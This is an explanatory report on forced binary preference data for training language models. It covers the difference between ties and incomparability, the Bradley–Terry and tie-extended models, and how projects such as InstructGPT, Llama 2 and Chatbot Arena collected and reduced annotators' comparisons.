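# Forced binary preference data and the cost of not letting people say that options are incomparable

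## What forced binary preference data are

Forced binary preference data are records of comparisons in which a person had to say which of two options was better. The person could not answer that the options were equally good, or that neither was better. Economists, political scientists and market researchers have long asked people to compare options in pairs, as Flanigan and Si (2026) note in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, and developers of AI systems now use such comparisons to teach language models which answers people like. To produce this training data, an annotator, who is a person or a model standing in for one, compares two answers to a prompt. The record usually contains the prompt, the answer the annotator picked, and the answer the annotator passed over. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the pairwise format remains common because it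 is simple and easily fits probabilistic models of choice.

Suppose a man who has just learned he has diabetes asks a chatbot what to expect. Answer A is accurate but blunt, listing the complications and how common they are. Answer B is kind but vaguer. A judge can say what is good about each answer but cannot rank them, even after rereading. Someone then corrects one small error in A, a wrong interval between blood tests, to produce A+. The judge immediately prefers A+ to A but still cannot rank A+ against B.

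If a judge is unsure which option is better but her screen has only two buttons, she will press one of them, and the record will look exactly like that of a judge who was sure.

### Four answers to a comparison

A fuller form would let her give any of the four answers in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026): the first option is better, the second is better, the two are equivalent, or none of these holds. The last answer, incomparability, is easy to mistake for a tie. The definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry distinguish the two using one relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. Asking whether it holds in each direction yields all four answers.

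| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A is better |
| No | Yes | B is better |
| Yes | Yes | Equal (indifference, or a tie) |
| No | No | Incomparable |

Completeness is the assumption that for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, so the bottom row never occurs. Transitivity is the assumption that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. A person whose preferences satisfy both has a total preorder, which is a single list from best to worst that may include ties. If there are no ties, the list is a total order. A person whose preferences satisfy transitivity but not completeness has a ranking with gaps. The strict definition of a partial order allows gaps but not ties between different options; here the term covers any ranking that leaves some pairs unranked.

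The judge's ranking has this kind of gap. She ranks A+ above A but does not rank B against either, which is consistent. She cannot consistently call A and B tied, though. If A+ is better than A, and A is exactly as good as B, then by transitivity A+ is better than B, which she denies. This is the small-improvement test. If one option is improved slightly and is still not preferred to the other, the two were not tied.

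Forced binary choice requires more than completeness because it also rules out ties. Suppose a judge has already recorded A+ over A and must now compare each with B. The two picks have four possible combinations. Three produce a total order, with B at the top, in the middle or at the bottom. The fourth, A over B and B over A+, produces a cycle in which A+ beats A, A beats B and B beats A+. A judge who tossed a coin for each pick would produce this cycle one time in four, without holding any cyclic preference.

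### Why a person might not pick

People hesitate over comparisons for several reasons, and most of them have nothing to do with incomparability.

The judge may lack information. If she does not know whether A has the complication rates right, she may be unable to choose until she looks them up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes such gaps as uniquely resolvable, meaning that observation or reflection would uncover an underlying complete ranking. An ambiguous prompt may also leave her unable to choose. OpenAI instructed its labelers for InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human comparisons, to skip inputs where the task was very unclear, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

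Or the options may be too close to tell apart. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so in a row of a thousand cups, each with one more grain than the last, a drinker will call neighbouring cups equal all the way along, although the cups at the two ends taste very different. Ties of this sort break transitivity, so the small-improvement test needs some care. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports field evidence that closeness matters from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models and may declare a draw. Across pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4%, rising to 21.1% among pairs with an estimated preference margin of at most 0.1. The pattern fits near-equality well, but it does not prove that each draw was a judgement of equality. Visitors who found two answers incomparable may also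 have declared a draw, and two models can have a small margin because each has about as many supporters as the other.

Conflict between objectives is different because the options may be very far apart. Flanigan and Si model one person as holding several priorities, each of which would rank all the options on its own. In one of their cases, a runaway trolley can spare either a thousand people or the person's own mother. Concern for numbers and concern for family give her strong reasons for opposite choices. In a companion case, the trolley can spare an old sandwich or a plastic bag, and none of her priorities gives her a reason to choose either. She might toss a coin in both cases, but she is indifferent only between the sandwich and the bag.

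In the diabetes example, suppose each answer is scored for accuracy and then for kindness, with A at (7, 3), A+ at (8, 3) and B at (4, 8). A+ has Pareto dominance over A: it is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Neither A nor A+ dominates B, but a judge could still compare them with B if she had an exchange rate between accuracy and kindness. With equal weights, for example, the totals are 10, 11 and 12, so B comes first. Suppose instead that she thinks accuracy deserves between 50% and 70% of the weight and cannot narrow the range further. A beats B only if accuracy gets more than 62.5%, and A+ beats B only if it gets more than about 56%. Both thresholds fall inside her range, so she cannot rank either answer against B, even with full information about the answers. She can still rank A+ above A, because it wins at every weight in the range.

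Two values are incommensurable if they have no common scale. Options with such values may still be comparable, for example when one option is excellent on both values and the other is poor on both.

A forced choice may also reflect a lack of effort, since an annotator near the end of a long shift may not have read the answers. Survey researchers have studied a closely related problem they call non-attitudes, which are replies from people who hold no opinion but want to be cooperative or avoid looking ignorant. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies this research to AI training data. It cites Philip Converse's 1964 finding that, on several political issues, people's answers to the same question months apart were close to random. It also concedes that comparing two concrete answers is often easier than answering an abstract political question,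 so the rate of empty replies may differ. An empty reply is recorded as a preference if the form forces a choice, but if the form lets annotators decline, the same annotator may do so, and the reply is recorded as an abstention, meaning that no answer was given, for whatever reason.

*Indecision Modeling* (2020) adds that people also balk at choosing when both options are too poor to endorse or both are very attractive, a cause that can overlap with the others. This is one reason a fourth button does not necessarily record incomparability. In the annotation scheme of *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026), the fourth label is "both bad / cannot judge". It covers both pairs of wrong answers and items that the annotator cannot assess reliably. Our diabetes judge, who has two decent answers and understands both, could not honestly use it.

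Hesitation within one person is different from disagreement between people, a distinction that *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) makes in its study of dilemmas about which of two patients should receive an organ. Suppose two groups of ten people each compare A and B. In the first group, five care most about accuracy and pick A, five care most about kindness and pick B, and nobody hesitates. In the second, all ten are torn and toss coins, which happen to fall evenly. The forced data from the two groups are identical. Agreement rates therefore reveal little about hesitation. The InstructGPT labelers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but nobody can tell from that figure alone how much of their disagreement came from firmly held but different views, different readings of "helpful", or guesses.

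### From picks to scores

To learn from picks, researchers need a rule that connects them to some underlying quantity. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952. It gives each option $i$ a single score $s_i$ and sets the chance that a person picks $i$ over $j$ at

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}.$$

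The predicted chance of picking one option over the other depends only on the difference between their scores. If the judge compares A+ and A many times and picks A+ nine times in ten, the model scores A+ about 2.2 points above A. Scores of 2.2 and 0 would give the same prediction as scores of 12.2 and 10. If the scores are equal, each option has a one-half chance of being picked.

Now suppose she tosses a coin whenever B is in the pair. Her even splits between A and B and between A+ and B would require all three options to have equal scores. But she picks A+ over A nine times in ten, so no set of scores reproduces her choices. If the three comparisons occur equally often, the maximum-likelihood fit places B halfway between A and A+, with A+ about 1.15 points above A. Under those scores, A+ beats A only 76% of the time. A+ also beats B 64% of the time, and B beats A 64% of the time, although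 she had no leaning in either comparison.

The misfit comes from the model's small number of parameters. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, count $n-1$ free parameters for $n$ options, against $n(n-1)/2$ separate pairwise probabilities, or two against three when there are three options. Having few parameters is a large part of the model's appeal when there are thousands of options and few comparisons of each, but it also means that every set of scores implies one consistent ordering. Flanigan and Si prove that Bradley–Terry and its relatives are the special case of their own model in which hesitation is just random noise around a single difference in scores. Forcing a pick is justified for people who hesitate this way, but the judge in the example is not one of them.

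### From scores to a trained system

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's picks to shape a model's behaviour through a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the generic method as two repeating phases, in which developers fit the reward model to human comparisons and then train another model to score well on it.

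InstructGPT shows the steps for a language model. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that its labelers had written themselves. Labelers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt, and each ranking broke down into pairs, six from a ranking of four and 36 from a ranking of nine. For each pair, with $y_w$ the answer that the labeler placed higher and $y_l$ the other, training lowers the loss

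$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the prompt and $\sigma$ is the S-shaped function in the Bradley–Terry formula. Lowering it pushes the picked answer's score up and the other's down. The strength of the push is one minus the probability that the reward model already gives to the recorded pick. So when the scores start out level the push is 0.5, and when the reward model already favours the picked answer at 90% the push is only 0.1. A coin toss between A and B can therefore move the scores more than a confident and obvious judgement does. Repeated tosses over the same pair would cancel out, but a single toss has nothing to cancel it.

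In the last step, the language model writes answers and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to raise those scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting version.

This pipeline does not require a forced choice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and let them mark either clip as better, the two as equally good, or the two as impossible to compare. They counted a tie as half a pick for each clip and left the incomparable pairs out of the database. Their reward model still scored every clip, so it ranked the clips in the omitted pairs too. For language models, annotators often answer on a graded scale, but in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his RLHF course, Lambert says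 that almost everyone reduces the answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal that RLHF already has, a high reward with a penalty for drift. For any reward function, the best possible model under that goal has a known formula, and they solve it backwards for the reward:

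$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same for the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $Z(x)$ is very expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and since Bradley–Terry uses only differences it cancels. What remains is a loss of the same shape as before:

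$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Developers can lower the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without reinforcement learning. DPO scores each answer by how much training has changed the model's probability of producing it. Each answer still gets a single number, and each pair still needs a winner and a loser.

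### Three positions on what to ask

Researchers disagree about which answers annotators should be able to give. Some would require a choice, arguing that choices are cheap to collect and easy to model, and that over many comparisons they reveal any leaning people have. Others would allow ties or graded answers, so that annotators can say that two options are about equal, or how much better one is, with all answers still on a single scale. Others would let annotators say that two options are incomparable, arguing that this answer gives information that no point on a single scale can express.

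## The case for requiring a choice

The case for making people choose began with the measurement of sensations. Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist, set out the basic model in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). When a person lifts a weight, Thurstone supposed, she has a sensation whose strength varies a little from one lift to the next. To compare two weights, she compares the two sensations she happens to have and names the stronger. In the simplest version, the sensations for weights $i$ and $j$ vary normally and independently around averages $\mu_i$ and $\mu_j$, with a standard deviation of one. The chance that she names $i$ is then

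$$P(i \succ j)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An experimenter can work backwards from the frequency of each pick to the distance between the averages. Nobody has to report how strong a sensation was or how sure she felt.

Thurstone soon used the method where there was nothing physical to measure, asking students which of two crimes was more serious. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 has the same structure with different noise. Fang and colleagues explain that its formula follows if each option's momentary value varies according to a Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, instead of a normal one. In both models, a person hesitates when the two momentary values are close, but one is still larger, so she always has an answer.

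### Why psychophysicists removed the "unsure" answer

Psychophysicists study how physical stimuli relate to sensations. In one of their standard experiments, two-alternative forced choice, a listener hears two short intervals and must say which one contained a faint tone. The experimenter does not let her answer that she is unsure, because people differ in how readily they say so, and that difference has nothing to do with how well they hear.

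Suppose two people compare the same pair of weights. For both, the felt difference is normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 in favour of the heavier weight and a standard deviation of 1, so they are equally sensitive. One judge is bold and says "unsure" only when the felt difference is smaller than 0.2 in either direction. The other is cautious and says it whenever the difference is smaller than 1.

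| Judge | Names the heavier | Names the lighter | Says "unsure" | Correct among definite answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 62% | 24% | 14% | 72% |
| Cautious | 31% | 7% | 62% | 82% |
| Either, if forced to choose | 69% | 31% | – | 69% |

If two judges are equally good at telling weights apart but one says "unsure" more often, an experimenter who discards the "unsure" answers will conclude that the cautious judge is better. Requiring both to choose every time correctly shows that they are equally good. It also recovers information that people do not know they have. In *On Small Differences in Sensation* (1884), Charles Sanders Peirce and Joseph Jastrow reported that people comparing slightly different pressures were right well over half the time even when they said they had no confidence in their answers.

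This argument for forced choice is good where its assumptions hold, as they do when judges compare two weights. One weight is heavier, and each judge feels a single difference that points one way or the other. The judge comparing two answers about diabetes feels two differences, one in accuracy and one in kindness, and they point in opposite directions. Forcing her to choose removes the effect of her caution, but it does not establish how much accuracy she would trade for kindness.

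### What a pick reveals about a preference

Economists came to forced choice for a different reason. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that they infer preferences from what people choose, instead of starting from a utility that nobody can observe. On this view, known as revealed preference, the evidence is what a person chooses when she has to choose, so her reports of hesitation matter little.

Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, work out how much an experimenter can learn this way. Their experimenter, Alice, shows Bob a series of pairs, and he must choose exactly one option from each. If he picks $x$ over $y$, Alice can conclude that $x$ is at least as good as $y$ for him, but not that it is better, because he may have been indifferent. If Bob were indifferent between all the options, he could have made any set of picks.

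To get further, Chambers and colleagues assume local strictness, which means that whenever $x$ is at least as good as $y$, there are options very near $x$ and $y$ for which the first is strictly better. This allows ties but not whole regions of them. Under some further technical conditions, any series of preferences that fits Bob's picks converges on his true preference as the picks accumulate. Alice therefore learns where his ties lie, even though he never reported one. A version of the result holds even if Bob makes mistakes, provided he picks the better option more than half the time whenever he is not indifferent. Alice then chooses the preference that conflicts least with his picks, without needing to know how often he errs.

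In the diabetes example, answer B scores 4 for accuracy and 8 for kindness. If the other answer's kindness is fixed at 3 and its accuracy varies, a judge who gives accuracy exactly 60% of the weight is indifferent when that accuracy is about 7.3. She picks B below that point and the other answer above it, so we can locate the tie from her forced picks. Our judge, whose weight for accuracy lies anywhere between 50% and 70%, has no such point. She cannot rank the two answers when the other answer's accuracy is between about 6.1 and 9. If she tosses a coin throughout that range, a preference fitted to her picks will still have a tie somewhere in it, at a point that depends on the coin. The theorem does not cover her, because Chambers and colleagues assume that Bob's preference is complete.

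### Hesitation as a frequency

Defenders of forced choice can accept that people hesitate and argue that the hesitation still appears in the data, as picks that split nearly evenly. If people favour one option 55% of the time, few will notice that they lean towards it, and many would say "unsure" if they could. But a thousand forced picks would give about 550 for that option, with a standard error of about 16, which is enough to establish a preference that would go undetected if everyone said "unsure".

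Repeated picks can preserve some evidence of incomparability, because an analyst with many picks from the same person could run the small-improvement test on them. If the picks still split evenly after a small improvement to A, A and B were probably not tied. But fitting a single score to each option would hide that pattern.

AI developers, however, rarely have repeated picks. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, observe that each comparison usually gets one label, since a second would roughly double the cost of annotation. A single label cannot show a frequency near 50%, because it records 100% for one answer. A reward model can still approximate a frequency by pooling similar pairs, and *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that standard RLHF relies entirely on such generalization to learn how strong a preference is. The paper's remedy keeps the forced pick and adds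 a second signal, such as how long the annotator took, because quick answers often indicate strong preferences. It ranks these signals only within similar groups, for example among one annotator's answers, so that slow readers are not mistaken for hesitant ones. Response time might separate strong preferences from weak ones, but it does little to distinguish equally good answers from incomparable ones, since both can cause a long pause.

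### A label from every query

Annotators are paid for their time, so a query that ends in "can't tell" costs about as much as one that ends in a pick. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair of clips. For an Atari game, 5,000 labels took about five hours, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. If contractors had declined one pair in ten, half an hour of that work would have produced nothing the reward model could use.

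Letting people decline to choose would lose answers to the most valuable queries. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models at once and showed people the pairs on which the models disagreed most, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing pairs at random. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) likewise directs more votes to pairs of models that perform similarly, where the ranking is least certain. These comparisons are also the hardest for people to judge. An "unsure" button also lets tired annotators avoid the effort of choosing, and survey researchers have run experiments on whether "no opinion" options attract people who could have answered.

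A label can be usable without being informative. Suppose that one pick in five is a coin toss, spread evenly over all pairs. A pair that attentive judges would split 90 to 10 then splits 82 to 18. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the two scores falls from about 2.2 to 1.5, but their order stays the same. Christiano and colleagues modeled this kind of noise by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, however obvious the comparison. Their correction works if random answers are equally likely on every comparison. It works less well if people answer at random mainly when accuracy conflicts with kindness, because the noise then falls on the comparisons from which the model should learn how to trade one against the other.

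Some of the reasons developers give for using comparisons do not support forcing a choice. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to apply one grading standard. Christiano and colleagues found them easier for people than numerical scores in some domains. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta chose a binary protocol for its chat model mainly to collect as wide a range of prompts as possible. The first two reasons favour comparing two answers over grading each one separately, and both are compatible with offering a third option. Only Meta's reason concerns how simple the task is, since annotators who spend less time on each comparison can write more prompts.

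### Scores that are easy to fit

Picks are also mathematically convenient. The Bradley–Terry loss for a single pick is a convex function of the two options' scores, so the total loss over all picks is convex too. Any local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so gradient descent reaches the best fit from any starting point.

The best-fitting scores are finite, and unique apart from a constant added to all of them, under a condition that Fang and colleagues trace to Ford in 1957. However the options are divided into two groups, some option in each group must have beaten one in the other. An option that has won all its comparisons breaks this condition, because raising its score always improves the fit, so the score grows without limit. Statisticians usually deal with this by adding a small penalty on large scores. Close calls also help, because they produce upsets that give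 weaker options wins over stronger ones, and an analyst who discards every close call may have no upsets left.

The model also needs few comparisons. Fang and colleagues survey results showing that the scores of $n$ options can be recovered when the share of pairs compared is on the order of $(\log n)/n$, if the pairs are chosen at random and the model is correct. For ten thousand options, that is about 46,000 of the roughly 50 million pairs, up to a constant factor. The scores are still meaningful if the model is wrong, because they are the ones that best fit the votes. Chiang and colleagues use standard errors that remain valid when Bradley–Terry does not describe the votes, so their intervals apply to the best-fitting scores even if no scores fit well.

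These advantages matter less for modern reward models than for rankings of a fixed list. The loss is convex in the scores, but a reward model computes its scores with a neural network, and the loss is not convex in the network's weights. Allowing ties also preserves convexity in the scores if a tie counts as half a pick for each option, because the loss is still a sum of convex terms. Convexity is a stronger argument against allowing a separate answer for incomparability, since models that accept one can lose convexity.

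### A system has to answer anyway

A chatbot has to send the man with diabetes something like A or something like B, even if the two answers are incomparable. If annotators leave the pair unranked, the reward model will still score both answers by extrapolating from other pairs. Those scores then effectively determine the choice, which a person who had read both answers could have made. Even a weak human preference seems a better basis for it.

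The chatbot has to send one answer, but it doesn't have to rank that answer first. It could send a blunt answer sometimes and a gentle one at other times, or ask the man which he would like. Xiao and colleagues argue that developers of generative models should care about the whole distribution of answers. If three people in five prefer the first answer, they suggest, a model that always gives it ignores the other two, while a model that gives it 60% of the time matches the group. They prove that a distribution matching every pairwise split exists exactly when the Bradley–Terry model fits the data. The chatbot can match a single evenly split pair by sending each answer half the time. No distribution can match all the splits among the three answers in the diabetes example, because no set of Bradley–Terry scores reproduces the judge's picks.

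Developers can also reply that conflicts between objectives are theirs to settle and that annotators should follow their decision. Christiano and colleagues did this for their simulated robots. They told contractors judging the one-legged "hopper" to look first at how far it moved to the right and to consider its height only if the two clips were roughly tied on distance, so contractors never had to trade one off against the other.

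OpenAI gave its InstructGPT labelers more elaborate guidance, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reproduces. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness in most cases. They could reverse that order if one answer was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task did not involve a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

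Such rules may remove much of the conflict. A judge who cannot decide between accuracy and kindness in general may have no difficulty once her employer tells her which matters more. But her picks then record how well she applied the employer's weights rather than what she prefers. In the hardest cases, she must still decide for herself how to trade one quality against the other, because the rules use phrases like "much more" and "only slightly". The weights can also change. OpenAI had earlier told its labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data.

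### What the labelling screens offered

Most of the influential projects collected more than the binary choice these arguments would suggest, then used only part of that data. Anthropic's project, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), is typical. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two possible responses at each turn, and had to choose one to continue the conversation. They could also indicate how strong their preference was.

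| Project | Answers available | What happened to them |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Left, right, "tie", "can't tell" | Ties counted as half a pick for each clip; "can't tell" discarded |
| InstructGPT | A ranking of four to nine answers, with ties encouraged | Split into pairs; tied pairs dropped |
| Anthropic's assistant | A pick and its strength | Weakest picks dropped; all others given equal weight |
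| *Llama 2* | A pick and one of four grades, the lowest being "negligibly better / unsure" | Reduced to chosen and rejected; grade kept as a margin |
| Chatbot Arena | A, B, "tie", "both are bad" | Published with all four labels |

The "can't tell" button comes closest to letting people say that two clips are incomparable, but the instructions gave it a broader meaning. Christiano and colleagues told contractors to use it if they did not understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. They expected many such answers for one simulated pendulum because it was often off the side of the screen. Most of the answers they discarded probably came from contractors who could not judge the clips, so little information was lost. But a contractor who understood both clips and was torn between them would have pressed the same button.

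OpenAI and Anthropic made their preference data binary only after people had given richer answers. InstructGPT labelers had already marked ties when OpenAI dropped them, so the cost of annotation cannot explain that step. Anthropic kept only preferences stronger than the weakest grade, which removed many close calls along with any real but slight leanings. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers collect and use such data, overstates this filter when it infers that Anthropic kept a pair only if one response was considerably better.

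Meta kept close comparisons in its preference data, and its figures are the best evidence in this report on how informative forced choices are in such cases. Annotators had to choose a response and then rate it as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure. Meta then measured how often its reward models agreed with the annotators' choices on held-out comparisons.

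| Reward model and test set | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness comparisons | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety model, safety comparisons | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

Both sides can cite the last column. Agreement about five points above chance suggests that "unsure" picks contain some leaning that a model can learn, much as Peirce and Jastrow found for pressures. But the signal is weak for a label that costs as much as any other, and the leaning may have little to do with quality. Annotators who cannot decide may favour the longer answer, and a reward model can learn that preference too. The bottom grade also includes both nearly equal answers and answers that an annotator cannot rank, so the figures do not show which kind is harder to predict.

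Meta used the grades to adjust the loss. For a pair with a margin $m$, the loss is $-\log\sigma(r_c-r_r-m)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. Stronger grades get larger margins, so the reward model must score those pairs further apart to reach the same loss. But even pairs with the lowest grade have a chosen response and a rejected one.

Meta also separated helpfulness from safety because the two sometimes conflict. Annotators compared responses for each under different guidelines, and Meta trained a reward model for each. It left out safety comparisons in which the annotator had chosen an unsafe response over a safe one, because it believed people would also prefer the safer response. Developers then combined the two scores with a rule of their own, so they weighed helpfulness against safety instead of the annotators.

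Chatbot Arena, which ranks models rather than training them, has forced answers the least. Visitors who cannot choose can keep chatting until a winner emerges, or press "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang and colleagues write out their method for two-way votes and add that it extends to ties and degrees of preference. The extra labels remain available, and *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) analyses 32,980 votes from the site with all four categories kept separate. In those data, "both are bad" is a kind of tie, which fits two equally useless answers but not two that are bad in different ways.

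Other recent work still requires annotators to pick one option. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people compare two clips of an agent moving past obstacles, choose one, and select reasons from a fixed list. The reasons add information about why the chosen clip won, but someone who was torn cannot record what was better about the other. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) uses a language model as the annotator and prompts it to output 1 or 2 for the summary that is best on coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality taken together. A program then extracts the label by matching the expected pattern. Two of the usual reasons for withholding a third answer, that annotators get bored and that they are paid by the hour, do not apply to a language model.

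### Majority labels from several judges

Xiao and colleagues give the most formal recent defence of binary labels. They ask why RLHF works well even though it violates standard principles of voting theory, such as Condorcet consistency. A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, taken one at a time, and a method is Condorcet consistent if it always ranks such an option first.

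Suppose five judges each compare three answers, X, Y and Z. Three of them rank X first, then Y, then Z. The other two rank Y first, then Z, then X. X is the Condorcet winner, since it beats both Y and Z by three votes to two. But if a developer pools all the labels and fits Bradley–Terry scores, Y gets the highest score, because the fitted scores rank the answers by their total share of wins. Y wins 40% of its comparisons with X and 100% with Z, for a total of 1.4, while X wins 60% against each, for a total of 1.2.

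Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the five labels on each pair with one label for the majority's choice. The scores then rank answers by their number of majority wins, a voting method called the Copeland rule. X has two wins, Y has one and Z has none, so X comes first. They prove that reward modelling on majority labels is Condorcet consistent if every judge has a complete and transitive ranking of all the answers. They assume there are no ties, and say that any ties can be resolved arbitrarily. They also prove that ordinary reward modelling is Condorcet consistent if exactly one person labels each pair, because every label is then its own majority. This second result holds even if the labels form cycles.

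Taking the majority vote hides how divided the annotators were, because a vote of three to two and a vote of five to nothing produce the same label. This is a problem for anyone who defends forced choice by saying that hesitation shows up in how often each option is chosen. Majority voting also creates the problem that Ford's condition rules out. A Condorcet winner never loses a majority comparison, so its score rises without limit unless the developer adds a penalty or stops training early.

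More importantly for forced choice, the result shows how to fairly combine the rankings of judges who disagree but have each made up their minds. It does not cover judges who cannot rank some options against each other. If five judges who cannot rank A against B each toss a coin, one option always gets a majority because the number of judges is odd, and the label looks the same as one from five judges who were certain.

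The single-label result applies to one conflicted judge, but it covers only her picks, not the preference behind them. Suppose the diabetes judge is the only person labeling A, A+ and B, and she tosses a coin whenever B is in the pair. If her picks form an order, the reward model will reproduce it, including B's place, which was decided by coin tosses. If they form a cycle, the best fit gives all three answers the same score, so the reward model rates A+ no higher than A, even though that was the only comparison she was sure about.

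## The case for ties and graded answers

People who favor allowing ties argue that if five judges pick between A and B at random because the two look equally good to them, the problem may be that the form has no "equal" option. They still assume that every option has a place on a single scale of quality, and they think a judge hesitates when the difference is too small for her to name a winner. "About equal" then accurately reports what she sees, and a forced pick replaces that report with noise. Graded answers extend the idea to larger differences by asking how much better one option is, with a tie as the zero point.

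### Two models of a tie

The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties in 1967, and Roger Davidson proposed another extension in 1970. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind both models.

Rao and Kupper treated a tie as a limit of perception. In the Bradley–Terry model, a judge feels the difference between two scores, $d=s_i-s_j$, plus some random noise, and picks whichever option the sum favours. Rao and Kupper added a threshold $\alpha$. She names $i$ only if the felt difference is above $\alpha$, names $j$ only if it is below $-\alpha$, and declares a tie if it falls in between. The noise follows a logistic distribution, so

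$$P(i \succ j)=\sigma(d-\alpha),\qquad P(j \succ i)=\sigma(-d-\alpha),$$

and a tie takes the remaining probability. With $\nu=e^{\alpha}$, that remainder works out as

$$P(i \sim j)=\frac{(\nu^2-1)\,e^{s_i}e^{s_j}}{(e^{s_i}+\nu e^{s_j})(e^{s_j}+\nu e^{s_i})}.$$

If $\nu=1$, the threshold is zero, nobody ties, and the formulas reduce to Bradley–Terry.

Davidson started instead from a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce had proposed for choices in general. The odds of picking $i$ over $j$ should be $e^{s_i}$ to $e^{s_j}$, however many of the answers are ties. Rao and Kupper's model breaks this rule. Davidson added a requirement that the chance of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning chances, which is the square root of their product. Ties are then common when either option could win and rare when one nearly always does. If the winning chances are $c\,e^{s_i}$ and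 $c\,e^{s_j}$, the chance of a tie is $\theta c\sqrt{e^{s_i}e^{s_j}}$, where $\theta$ sets how common ties are. The three must add up to one, which fixes $c$ and gives

$$P(i \sim j)=\frac{\theta\sqrt{e^{s_i}e^{s_j}}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}+\theta\sqrt{e^{s_i}e^{s_j}}}.$$

Setting $\nu=2$ and $\theta=1$ makes equally scored options tie one time in three under either model.

| Model | Difference in scores | $i$ better | Tie | $j$ better |
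|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 0 | 50% | – | 50% |
| Rao–Kupper, $\nu=2$ | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Davidson, $\theta=1$ | 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Bradley–Terry | 2 | 88% | – | 12% |
| Rao–Kupper, $\nu=2$ | 2 | 79% | 15% | 6% |
| Davidson, $\theta=1$ | 2 | 67% | 24% | 9% |

At a difference of 2, $e^{2}$ is about 7.39. Under Rao–Kupper, $i$ wins with probability 7.39/(7.39 + 2), or 0.79, and $j$ with probability 1/(1 + 14.78), or 0.06, which leaves 0.15 for a tie. Under Davidson, the tie term is $e^{1}$, about 2.72, so the probability of a tie is 2.72/(7.39 + 1 + 2.72), or 0.24. The ratio between the two tie probabilities grows with the difference. At a difference of 4, Rao–Kupper predicts a tie 3% of the time and Davidson 12%.

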